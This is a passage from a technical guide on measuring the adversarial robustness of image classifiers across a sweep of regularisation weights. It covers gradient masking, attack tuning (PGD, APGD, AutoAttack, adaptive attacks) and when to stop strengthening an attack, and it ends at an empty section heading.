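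Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, repeated the temperature sweep from 1 to 100 with a better attack and measured how far an image had to move before the network misclassified it. If temperature conferred robustness, this distance should have grown with T, but the correlation between them was −0.05. They also repaired the older attack by dividing the scores by T before taking gradients, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that this defeated the defence. Dividing every score by T leaves the network's decisions unchanged, so the older attack had missed adversarial examples that already existed, and almost all of the apparent gain across the original sweep was attack gap.

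Saturation can also create a plateau. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) raised T as far as 5,000 in networks that label every pixel of an image. Measured robustness rose in all three test cases, but in one the gains above T ≈ 100 were negligible. The paper presents the rise as evidence that distillation works against its attacks. But once a gradient has rounded to zero, a higher temperature cannot weaken the attack any further, so the curve would level off in the same way even if R had never changed.

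### Zero gradients without a defence

Networks can saturate without any defence if the task is easy enough. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. When they ran 20-step PGD on a small residual network trained on clearly blank or filled bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images they tried.

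A hand calculation on two similar images traced the failure to the last layer. One image had scores of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and gave a zero gradient, while the other had a margin of 36.6 and gave a usable gradient. The wrong class's probability for the first image is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Some hardware keeps numbers this small and some sets them to zero, so the same network could be attackable on one machine and not on another.

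A stronger version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss left this network at 100% accuracy even at ε = 255/255, where the attacker can replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so R must be zero. When Mahmood and colleagues instead used the difference between the two scores as the attack's loss, accuracy fell to 92.1% at ε = 32/255 and to 0% at ε = 255/255. For a version of the network also trained on ambiguous marks, accuracy at ε = 16/255 was 64.7% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the score difference.

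*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reported milder cases of this in ordinary networks before Mahmood and colleagues, who believe they were the first to observe it in undefended classifiers. In a small CIFAR-10 network trained without weight decay, the images that survived FGSM at ε = 8/255 had an average margin of 18.7, against 7.2 for those it broke. Many of the surviving images had losses below 10⁻⁸.

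Lee and Chandrakasan then attacked the survivors again, using the second most likely class as the label in the loss so that the loss stayed large. They compared the network with one trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. The table shows how many points of accuracy the correction removed:

| Attack | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 8.71 | 4.48 |
| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
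| PGD, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 2.84 | 0.57 |

Weight decay keeps the parameters small, which limits the scores and the margins. This part of the attack gap should therefore shrink as the regularisation weight rises, the reverse of what happened with distillation. Two values are too few to establish that trend, though, and very strong weight decay creates a different problem. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a larger network with weight decay that increased during training. After they corrected for near-zero losses, the network still kept 7.11% accuracy under five-step PGD, against 0.12% for a network with no regularisation. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%. The gap for a five-step attack could thus shrink at moderate regularisation weights and grow again at large ones.

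In another of their experiments, they removed more and more parameters from a large network trained without weight decay. As the network became sparser, adversarial accuracy fell by more than 25 points under uncorrected attacks but by less than one point under corrected attacks. The original network was more confident than the pruned ones but no more robust, so the trend came from the uncorrected attacks.

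### Loss surfaces with many local maxima

A gradient can also be large and still point the wrong way. Let t be the change in one pixel, and suppose the loss rises steadily along t with a fine ripple on top:

```
ℓ(t)  = s·t + A·sin(ωt)
ℓ′(t) = s + A·ω·cos(ωt)
```

Suppose a ripple has a wavelength of 0.002, about half a brightness level, and Aω = 10s. Across ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, the steady rise adds 0.031s to the loss, ten times the ripple's height of about 0.003s, so the ripple hardly affects whether an adversarial example exists. But the derivative is positive at only 53% of points, so an attack that follows its sign does little better than choosing each pixel's direction at random. More steps and restarts help only slowly, and a short attack will miss adversarial examples that it would have found on a smooth surface.

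Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far a loss surface departs from the straight-line prediction that the gradient gives at the image:

```
γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of   | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |
```

In the ripple example, the slope at t = 0 is 11s. Extrapolating this slope to t = ε gives a rise of 0.345s, but the true rise is about 0.031s, so γ is roughly 0.31s, ten times the true rise.

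The measure also limits how much damage an attack can do. For every allowed δ,

```
| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) |  ≤  | δ·∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)
```

A cross-entropy loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability. If an image has a loss of 0.1, the gradient term never exceeds 0.1 and γ is 0.1, then the loss stays below 0.69 throughout the allowed set and no attack can succeed. If γ is 10, the bound is too loose to rule out an attack. Qin and colleagues estimate γ with a 50-step gradient search, which can miss the true maximum, so a low estimate doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

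They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps in adversarial training. The strong attack in the last column tries every wrong class as a target:

| PGD steps in training | Order of γ | Clean | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

With one or two steps, the loss surface became jagged and the network had no robustness to the strong attack. The change between two and four steps is abrupt and does not show in clean accuracy.

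When a penalty relies on an attack inside the training loop, a network can lower it by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface on which that attack fails. A larger weight increases the pressure towards both, so when the inner attack takes only one or two steps, the gap may well grow with the weight. Qin and colleagues propose penalising γ itself, which should have the opposite effect because it smooths the surface. Going from a weaker attack to their strongest one lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for their method (53.3% to 51.1%) and by 5.6 points for adversarial training (54.4% to 48.8%). Under the weaker attack, adversarial training therefore wrongly appeared to be the more robust of the two. These results compare two methods, not several weights, but they show that a penalty can make a network easier to evaluate.

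Some roughness comes from ordinary network components. ReLU layers pass on only positive values, and max-pooling layers pass on only the largest value in each small window, so a perturbation can change which values get through. In a small CIFAR-10 network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM step at ε = 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling choices. The gradient at the original image then describes a somewhat different function from the one that processes the perturbed image. Smoothing these operations during the attack usually changed accuracy against PGD by well under a percentage point, so this source of roughness matters mainly for one-step attacks.

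### Surfaces that are flat at the image

As noted earlier, a gradient penalty can leave the loss flat at an image but steep a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, analyse this with a quadratic approximation:

```
ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ r·Hr
```

Here g is the gradient at the image and H the matrix of second derivatives. Let ν be the largest curvature in H and c the rise in loss that would cause a misclassification. The shortest perturbation r* that fools the network then satisfies

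```
‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )
```

As the gradient shrinks to zero, the right-hand side and the upper bound they derive both tend to √(2c/ν). Flattening the gradient further then adds no robustness, and only lower curvature helps. With c = 0.5 and ν = 100, an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.1, well inside the Euclidean bound of 0.5 that Lee and Chandrakasan use. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore warn that small gradients can give "a false sense of robustness".

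How much this hinders an attack depends on where the attack starts. At the image itself, the gradient is nearly zero, and rounding errors may determine its sign. At a random offset r₀, the quadratic model gives a gradient of about Hr₀, which is largest along the directions of high curvature, so PGD with a random start can usually leave the flat region. It will still fail if that region is wide enough to contain the random starts.

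The gap between one-step and repeated attacks reflects this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255 before and after a short period of training on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature. Before this training, accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. FGSM missed adversarial examples that PGD found for about 38% of images in the curved network and about 4% in the flatter one.

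They then penalised curvature directly, by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient a short step away. At ε = 8/255 their larger network had 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 41.1% under 100 steps, so the extra steps made almost no difference. Robustness is easier to overestimate with the older penalty on the gradient itself. Lee and Chandrakasan used it to train a network that had 24.9% accuracy under FGSM and 12.8% under PGD, and their corrections to PGD did not change the second figure. An experimenter who swept the weight of that penalty and measured only with FGSM would report about twice the accuracy for this network that PGD gives.

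### Random layers

Some networks add noise to their internal values or drop units at random when they classify an image. An attack then sees a different gradient on every pass. Suppose a pixel's derivative has mean μ and standard deviation σ over these draws, with roughly normal noise. If the attack averages k gradients, the chance that it gets the sign right is

```
P(correct sign) = Φ( √k · |μ| / σ )
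```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For |μ|/σ = 0.1, a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, 100 draws 84% and 400 draws 98%.

Changing the regularisation weight can weaken an attack if the penalty affects the noise, as in information-bottleneck training, where a larger weight favours noisier internal features. If the noise's standard deviation σ doubles, the attack needs four times as many draws to do equally well. If the number of draws k stays fixed as the weight increases, the attack gap will tend to grow.

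Randomness can also make the measured accuracy too low. If the network misclassifies an unperturbed image on 5% of passes, and one success in any restart counts, 20 restarts will "break" the image 64% of the time. If an image counts as correct in R when most passes classify it correctly, the measured accuracy can then fall below R, and the inequality g ≥ 0 no longer holds. Classifying each supposed adversarial example several times and counting the majority answer avoids this.

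### TRADES and masking at low weights

In the TRADES sweep described earlier, masking was worst at the lowest regularisation weight, so heavier regularisation does not always cause more masking. Li and colleagues also counted how often masking occurs, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with ten random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which searches at random and uses only the network's outputs. A gradient attack uses more information about the network, so it should not do this much worse than random search unless the gradients are misleading.

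The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten at a learning rate of 0.1:

| Weight β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the weight rises, masking becomes rarer at some batch sizes and stays equally common at the others. The weight at which it disappears depends on the other settings. With a batch size of 128 and β = 3, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced the count from ten runs out of ten to zero, while at β = 1 all ten runs were unstable at every learning rate tried. Zero failures in ten runs doesn't prove a setting safe, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is still 26%.

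The number of classes seems to matter too. With a batch size of 256 and β = 1, only one of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6.

The two β = 3 runs compared earlier, which differ only in the seed, show how the masking looks under each part of AutoAttack:

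| Attack | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD with a score-difference loss | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| All four of AutoAttack's parts | 20.3% | 10.4% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. These three gradient-based attacks already show that the masked run is less robust than its PGD-10 accuracy suggests, but Square Attack accounts for most of the remaining fall. The pattern extended beyond this pair. On average, unstable runs scored 27.6% under PGD-10 and 12.9% under AutoAttack, while regular runs scored 24.4% and 20.1%. Choosing the best seed by PGD-10 accuracy would therefore tend to select a masked run.

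Li and colleagues trace the problem to the attack inside the TRADES loss. In the run they examined closely, accuracy on perturbed training images suddenly caught up with accuracy on clean ones and in some epochs overtook it, so the perturbations were helping the network classify. At the same time, the gradient of the divergence term spiked while that of the classification term stayed steady. They conclude that the network had overfitted to the training attack and developed a rugged loss surface. Adversarial logit pairing, which matches clean and perturbed outputs as TRADES does, also appeared robust until it was tested with stronger attacks.

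Some runs recovered without intervention. Li and colleagues imitated this recovery by adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the epoch after a sign of masking appeared. With the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, level with the regular runs. Masking in TRADES therefore seems to occur by chance in some runs, and β changes its probability. The average attack gap at a given weight depends largely on how many of the seeds produced masking.

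It is less clear why low weights should make the event more likely. The learning rate probably doesn't explain it. Raising β acts somewhat like raising the learning rate, and higher learning rates made masking more common, yet a larger β still helped.

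## Strengthening the attack at every weight

Because a penalty can change how well an attack works, the experimenter has to search for a strong attack at every regularisation weight. It makes sense to start with the changes that take the least compute and effort: first PGD's step size and number of steps, then restarts, other losses, AutoAttack, and finally an attack designed for the defence being tested.

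An image counts as broken if any of these attacks succeeds at any point in its run. This follows from the definition of R, which requires a correct answer under every allowed perturbation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the best attack for each image instead of the attack with the best average. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell to 31.19% under the best single attack and to 29.35% under four attacks together, because the attacks broke partly different sets of images. The rule also saves time, since each new attack only has to run on the images that earlier ones failed to break.

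Choosing attack settings on the test images doesn't inflate the result the way choosing checkpoints on them does, because with a deterministic network the measured accuracy can't fall below R however many settings are tried. Unequal searching can still distort the curve, since a weight tested with fifty settings will tend to look less robust than one tested with five. Every weight should therefore get the same search, even if the best settings differ between weights.

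### Step size and number of steps

PGD with T steps of size α can move a pixel by at most αT. The allowed range is 2ε wide, so if αT is smaller than 2ε, a pixel that starts at one edge cannot reach the other. Published evaluations have used attacks that could not cross the full range. The default attack that Mosbach and colleagues examined on MNIST takes 40 steps of 2.55 brightness levels, or 102 levels in total, but the range is 153 levels wide. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined an ensemble of networks whose inventors had used 10 steps of ε/10, which covers half the range. Tripling the step size lowered the ensemble's accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%.

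Steps can also be too large, which makes the attack overshoot maxima instead of converging. Croce and Hein ran PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks. A step of ε/4 with momentum was best on average, but the best choice varied between networks. The 2ε step was much worse than the others on most networks, but best on some whose gradients seemed to be masked. They suggest that PGD with such a large step acts as an informed random search, which suits a surface with misleading gradients. A sweep may contain both kinds of network, in which case any single step size is a poor choice at some weight.

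A workable grid combines step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε and 2ε with runs of 20, 100 and 500 steps. These twelve settings require 2,480 gradient steps per image, which is feasible for 1,000 test images at each weight. If the best setting lies at the edge of the grid, the grid should grow in that direction.

APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, replaces much of this grid. It starts with a step of 2ε and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. APGD halves the step either if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After halving, it returns to the best point found, so the smaller steps refine a promising region.

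With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks. It lost mainly on the networks where a step of 2ε worked best. Where masking is likely, the experimenter should also run at least the 2ε version of PGD.

An attack can converge to a poor solution, so a loss that stops rising during a run is not enough to show that the attack has had enough steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* treats the flattening of the loss within 20 steps as a sign that PGD has nearly converged. But when Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes, the loss tended to level off below the value that APGD reached.

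### Restarts and the logit-pairing case

If one restart breaks a particular image with probability q, the image survives r independent restarts with probability (1 − q)^r. When q is 0.001, the image survives 100 restarts 90% of the time, 1,000 restarts 37% of the time, and 10,000 restarts almost never. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final losses of 10,000 restarts on individual images and found that PGD succeeded on some of them only from a good starting point.

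Besides logit squeezing and adversarial logit pairing, they tested clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the scores of pairs of unaltered images. After a grid search over step size and number of steps, they repeated the improved attack 10,000 times. Their MNIST results, for perturbations of up to 76.5 brightness levels, were:

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
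|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Better step settings alone removed 31.6 points from logit squeezing and 2.5 points from adversarial training. An undefended network scored 0% under every one of these attacks. A comparison under default PGD would therefore credit squeezing with a gain of 70.6 points, of which at most 5 are real. (The squeezing network also had noise added to its training images, so even those 5 points may not come from the penalty.)

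Restarts can also change which method looks best. Adding adversarial pairing to adversarial training seems to help under both single-start attacks but to hurt after 10,000 restarts. The final difference of 2.3 points on 1,000 images is only about one and a half standard errors, so this reversal may be due to chance. A clearer reversal occurred on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, where logit squeezing scored 27.0% under default PGD and adversarial training scored 16.0%. Under tuned PGD with 100 restarts, squeezing scored 1.7% and adversarial training 6.7%.

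On ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, running the attack for more steps was enough to defeat adversarial logit pairing. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that the defence's inventors had released. The inventors had claimed 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255 against targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy substantially, and with up to 1,000 steps it fell to 0.6%. Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, lowered it to 0.1%.

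The inventors accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The attack therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it did not directly test the networks behind the published figures. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the attack needed more steps on this network than on an undefended one, although adversarial accuracy ended near 0% on both. A short attack would have made the defended network look more robust when it only took more steps to attack.

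Each study tested only one weight per method. The MNIST networks used 0.5 for squeezing and clean pairing and 1.0 for adversarial pairing, and the ImageNet study attacked one released network. The studies show that a logit penalty can produce an attack gap of tens of points, but not whether that gap grows or shrinks with the weight.

### Other losses

Cross-entropy has a second weakness besides vanishing gradients, because a higher loss doesn't always mean that the attack is closer to success. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. The network still classifies the input correctly, and the loss is 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and the other two 0.50 and 0.05. The network misclassifies this input, but the loss is 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would keep the first perturbation.

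Losses based directly on the logits z avoid this. For an image with correct class y:

```
margin loss    = max over i ≠ y of z_i  −  z_y
DLR loss       = ( max over i ≠ y of z_i  −  z_y ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )
loss for one target class t  =  z_t − z_y
```

The margin loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin loss by the difference between the largest and third-largest scores. If the scores are 10, 8 and 3 and the first class is correct, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/7. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the margin loss to −200 but does not change the DLR loss. This matters in a sweep over the weight of a penalty that changes the size of the scores. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so the margin loss is the natural choice for a two-class network.

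In tests on networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using the DLR loss on some networks, and at most 5 points lower on others. Neither loss gave the stronger attack on every network, so both belong in the search.

The third loss targets one wrong class for the whole run, and the attack repeats for each wrong class in turn. An untargeted attack follows whichever wrong class has the highest score at each step, so it may fail even when targeting another class would succeed. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack was stronger than five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 networks, by 12.5 points in the largest case. On MNIST, it was slightly weaker on six of nine networks. For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein target only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original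 image. Trying every wrong class can be impractical. Qin and colleagues estimated that it could take several days on ImageNet, even with 50 graphics processors.

Which training method performs best can depend on the attack. The reversal Qin and colleagues found between adversarial training and their own penalty, local linearity regularisation, also appears in their wider comparison of four methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with the same type of network and all 10,000 test images. The comparison also includes curvature regularisation, the penalty from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

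| Training method | 20-step attack | Untargeted margin attack | Every wrong class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| TRADES | 51.6% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Curvature regularisation | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.4% |

The first attack takes 20 steps of ε/10 along the sign of the gradient. The other two take 200 steps with 20 restarts and use Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. Adversarial training ranks first under the weakest attack and third under the strongest. Its accuracy drops by 8.0 points between them, compared with 3.1 for local linearity regularisation. Local linearity regularisation's final lead of 2.3 points is more than three standard errors, but with only one reported network per method, it could still partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

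Part of the last fall may also come from extra steps rather than the new loss, since going through nine wrong classes takes nine times as many. The two attacks also used different step-size schedules. The comparison doesn't cover a range of weights either, because Qin and colleagues chose their penalty's weights by a sweep but reported only the chosen pair. Two weights of a single penalty could swap ranks in the same way, and only a strong attack at both would reveal it.

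### AutoAttack

After these stages, the experimenter should run AutoAttack with its standard settings, partly because other papers report it. Its four parts search in different ways:

| Part | How it searches | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss inside the allowed set | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | Pursues nine wrong classes one at a time | 9 × 100 steps |
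| Targeted FAB | Approximates the boundary with each of nine classes by a flat surface and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's outputs | 5,000 queries |

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one network, and more than 10 points lower for 13. The exception was a network from Qin and colleagues, whose accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% under the original attack. The original attack used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack uses about 1,900 plus the queries made by its black-box attack.

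Combining different attacks protects against the failure of any one of them. On one network, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the strongest attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for targeted APGD. Targeted APGD was most often the strongest attack on colour photographs, while Square Attack was the strongest on MNIST.

Fixed settings make AutoAttack results comparable between papers, but they don't make the attack equally strong at every regularisation weight. In the same tests, one network has a discontinuous activation function that makes its gradients unhelpful to an attack. AutoAttack left it with 18.5% accuracy. Square Attack alone, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of AutoAttack's 5,000 queries and one run, left 8.0% on a subset of 500 images. If a penalty pushes networks towards having similarly unhelpful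 gradients, AutoAttack will overestimate robustness by more as the weight increases. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

It is still commonly used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to compare networks at several perturbation sizes, with 1,024 images for each. That would be too few images for a sweep that looks for differences of one or two percentage points.

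### An attack fitted to the defence

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the finished defence and is limited only by the threat model. Tramèr and colleagues built such attacks against thirteen published defences and showed that every one was substantially less robust than claimed, although nearly all of the original papers had already included an adaptive attack. The new attacks were mostly simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own analysis.

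One of the thirteen defences trains a network to place each image's internal features near a fixed centre for its class, then classifies the image by the nearest centre. The network's highest class score was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, a spread that makes cross-entropy hard to optimise. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Moving the features directly towards each wrong class's centre lowered it to below 0.5%. When a defence changes the training loss, the experimenter should therefore attack the quantity that the new loss controls.

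In another case, the problem was numerical instability in the defence's code, which combined several networks through a chain of exponentials and logarithms. The defence's reported adversarial accuracy was 57%. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unneeded operations and switched to a margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class, used five restarts and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step, which brought accuracy below 5%.

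A training penalty often leaves no special component in the finished network, so there may be nothing to bypass. For example, the ensemble mentioned earlier was trained with two added penalties to make its member networks disagree in useful ways. Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason why these should mask gradients, and ordinary attacks with better settings were enough. When a penalty acts on internal features, it is sensible to add an attack that moves an image's features towards those of an image from another class. When a penalty affects random layers, the attack needs the gradient averaging described earlier.

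An attack most clearly needs to be fitted to the defence when the defence changes the finished network. *MeanSparse* (2024) takes a trained network and sparsifies its features around the mean of each channel, just before the activation function. An operation that maps a whole range of values to the same number has a zero derivative over that range, which can block a gradient attack. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the real operation when computing the network's output and substituting a smooth one when computing gradients.

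RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists each entry's accuracy under AutoAttack and under the best attack that anyone has reported. Its entries in April 2026 included two networks with and without the *MeanSparse* operation:

| Dataset and network | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, original network | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |
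| CIFAR-10, original network | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Under AutoAttack, *MeanSparse* adds 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Under APGD with BPDA, both gains become losses of about half a point. The accuracies in the table are all upper bounds on R, so they don't prove that the operation makes a network worse, but the evidence for an improvement disappears. A leaderboard column marks entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, but the CIFAR-100 entry is not marked.

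The operation has a strength parameter, α, which is zero for the original network. A sweep over α would be open to the same error as a sweep over a regularisation weight, because a higher α might raise accuracy under AutoAttack by blocking more of the gradient.

For most entries, AutoAttack and the best known attack give the same accuracy. On the CIFAR-100 list they differ for only 4 of 38 networks, and for three of those by 0.11 points or less. This is encouraging for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it may also reflect a lack of attempts, since a fitted attack takes work and many entries may never have been tested with one. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations to guard against defences that fit AutoAttack too closely.

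### Reusing perturbations across the sweep

The networks in a sweep share the same test images and threat model, so perturbed images made against one network can be used to attack the others with little extra computation. At each weight, the experimenter saves the final perturbed version of every image, whether or not the attack succeeded. Every other network in the sweep then classifies these saved images. An original image counts as broken at a given weight if the network trained with that weight misclassifies any saved version of it. All networks must receive the images in the same pixel scale, and each saved perturbation must lie within the same ε.

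With nine weights, 10,000 test images and one saved version of each image per weight, each network classifies an extra 80,000 images from the other eight weights. A direct attack with 20 restarts of 200 steps takes 40 million gradient steps per network.

Reusing perturbations across networks helps most when some weights cause gradient masking and others don't. The attack can use the informative gradients of one network to find perturbations that also fool a network whose own gradients are useless. In an invented example, direct attacks leave adversarial accuracy at 50%, 51% and 52% for weights of 1, 10 and 100, and reused perturbations lower these figures to 49.8%, 50.2% and 43%. The curve looked flat under direct attacks, but if the first two lowered figures are close to R, robustness at weight 100 is at least seven points lower than at weight 10. Networks trained with different seeds at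 the same weight can also supply perturbations, which would suit TRADES, where masking affects only some seeds.

The saved images can also serve as starting points for new PGD runs. A perturbation that nearly fools the network at λ = 10 may need only a few more steps to fool it, in cases where a random start would have failed.

Croce and Hein similarly reused perturbations across three variants of one randomised classifier, JEM-0, JEM-1 and JEM-10. They attacked JEM-0 and tested the resulting images on the other two, because the random component had little influence. At ε = 8/255, the original paper's figures imply robust accuracies of about 20%, 42% and 48%, a rise of 28 points. The perturbations lowered these to 6.4%, 8.2% and 9.9%, so at most a small part of that rise was real. Fewer perturbations may carry over between networks trained separately at different weights, because these are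 less alike than the three variants. A failure to transfer is therefore not evidence of robustness, and reuse can only supplement the direct attack.

### When to stop

No attack budget is large enough to guarantee that the gap between measured and true adversarial accuracy is zero. To decide when to stop, the experimenter can usefully plot accuracy at each weight against the logarithm of effort, where effort is the number of gradient steps per image, summed over restarts and target classes. The logarithm suits restarts in particular because an image that breaks with probability q per restart typically survives about 1/q restarts. Each tenfold increase in restarts therefore mostly breaks images that are about ten times harder to break than those broken by the previous increase.

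The search for a stronger attack can stop when a tenfold increase in effort and a different kind of attack each lower accuracy by less than a chosen tolerance at every weight. The tolerance should be small compared with the differences the sweep is meant to detect. For telling a plateau from a 2-point change, a tolerance of half a point (50 images out of 10,000) is reasonable.

The MNIST results above show that this is hard to achieve. Over the four tenfold increases from one start to 10,000, logit squeezing lost 34 points, an average of 8.5 per tenfold increase, and adversarial training lost 4.7, an average of about 1.2. Both averages exceed a tolerance of half a point, although the accuracies may have flattened towards the end of the range. Even the 88.0% for adversarial training may therefore be noticeably above R.

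The rule fails if the experimenter increases only one kind of effort. Tramèr and colleagues recorded each stage of their attack on the ensemble, whose two penalty weights were fixed at 2 and 0.5:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inventors' settings | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| More than 250 steps | 10% |
| Three restarts of 250 steps | 7% |
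| Attack along the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeats of the boundary attack | 0% |

An experimenter who varied only the number of steps would have stopped at 10%, even though R was zero. The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the border between right and wrong answers. It reaches points that PGD misses by working outwards from the original.

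An accuracy curve can also stay flat as attack effort increases because the attack cannot make progress. If the gradient is exactly zero, ten thousand steps lower accuracy no more than ten. The rule can show that an attack needs more work, but a weak attack can still pass it, so separate tests are necessary.

If the budget runs out while adversarial accuracy is still falling, the rate of decline is still informative. Suppose λ = 1 gives 52% and loses 0.2 points per tenfold increase in attack effort, while λ = 30 gives 54% and loses 2 points. If both trends continued, slightly more than one further tenfold increase would erase the larger weight's lead, so the order of the two weights is unsettled.

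## Checking whether the attack is failing

Several tests can show directly that an attack is failing. A bad result shows that the attack is weak on the network tested, but a good result rules out only one kind of fault. Each regularisation weight in the sweep needs its own tests.

Many of these tests come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who included an item only if they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaw it would have revealed. One item, which suits a sweep especially well, is to show that attacks succeed when a constant meant to make them harder has a bad value. When the penalty is the only defence, this means attacking the network trained at λ = 0. A sound attack should bring its accuracy close to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack code probably has a bug. An attack that succeeds at λ = 0 may still fail at λ = 30.

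### Growing the perturbation

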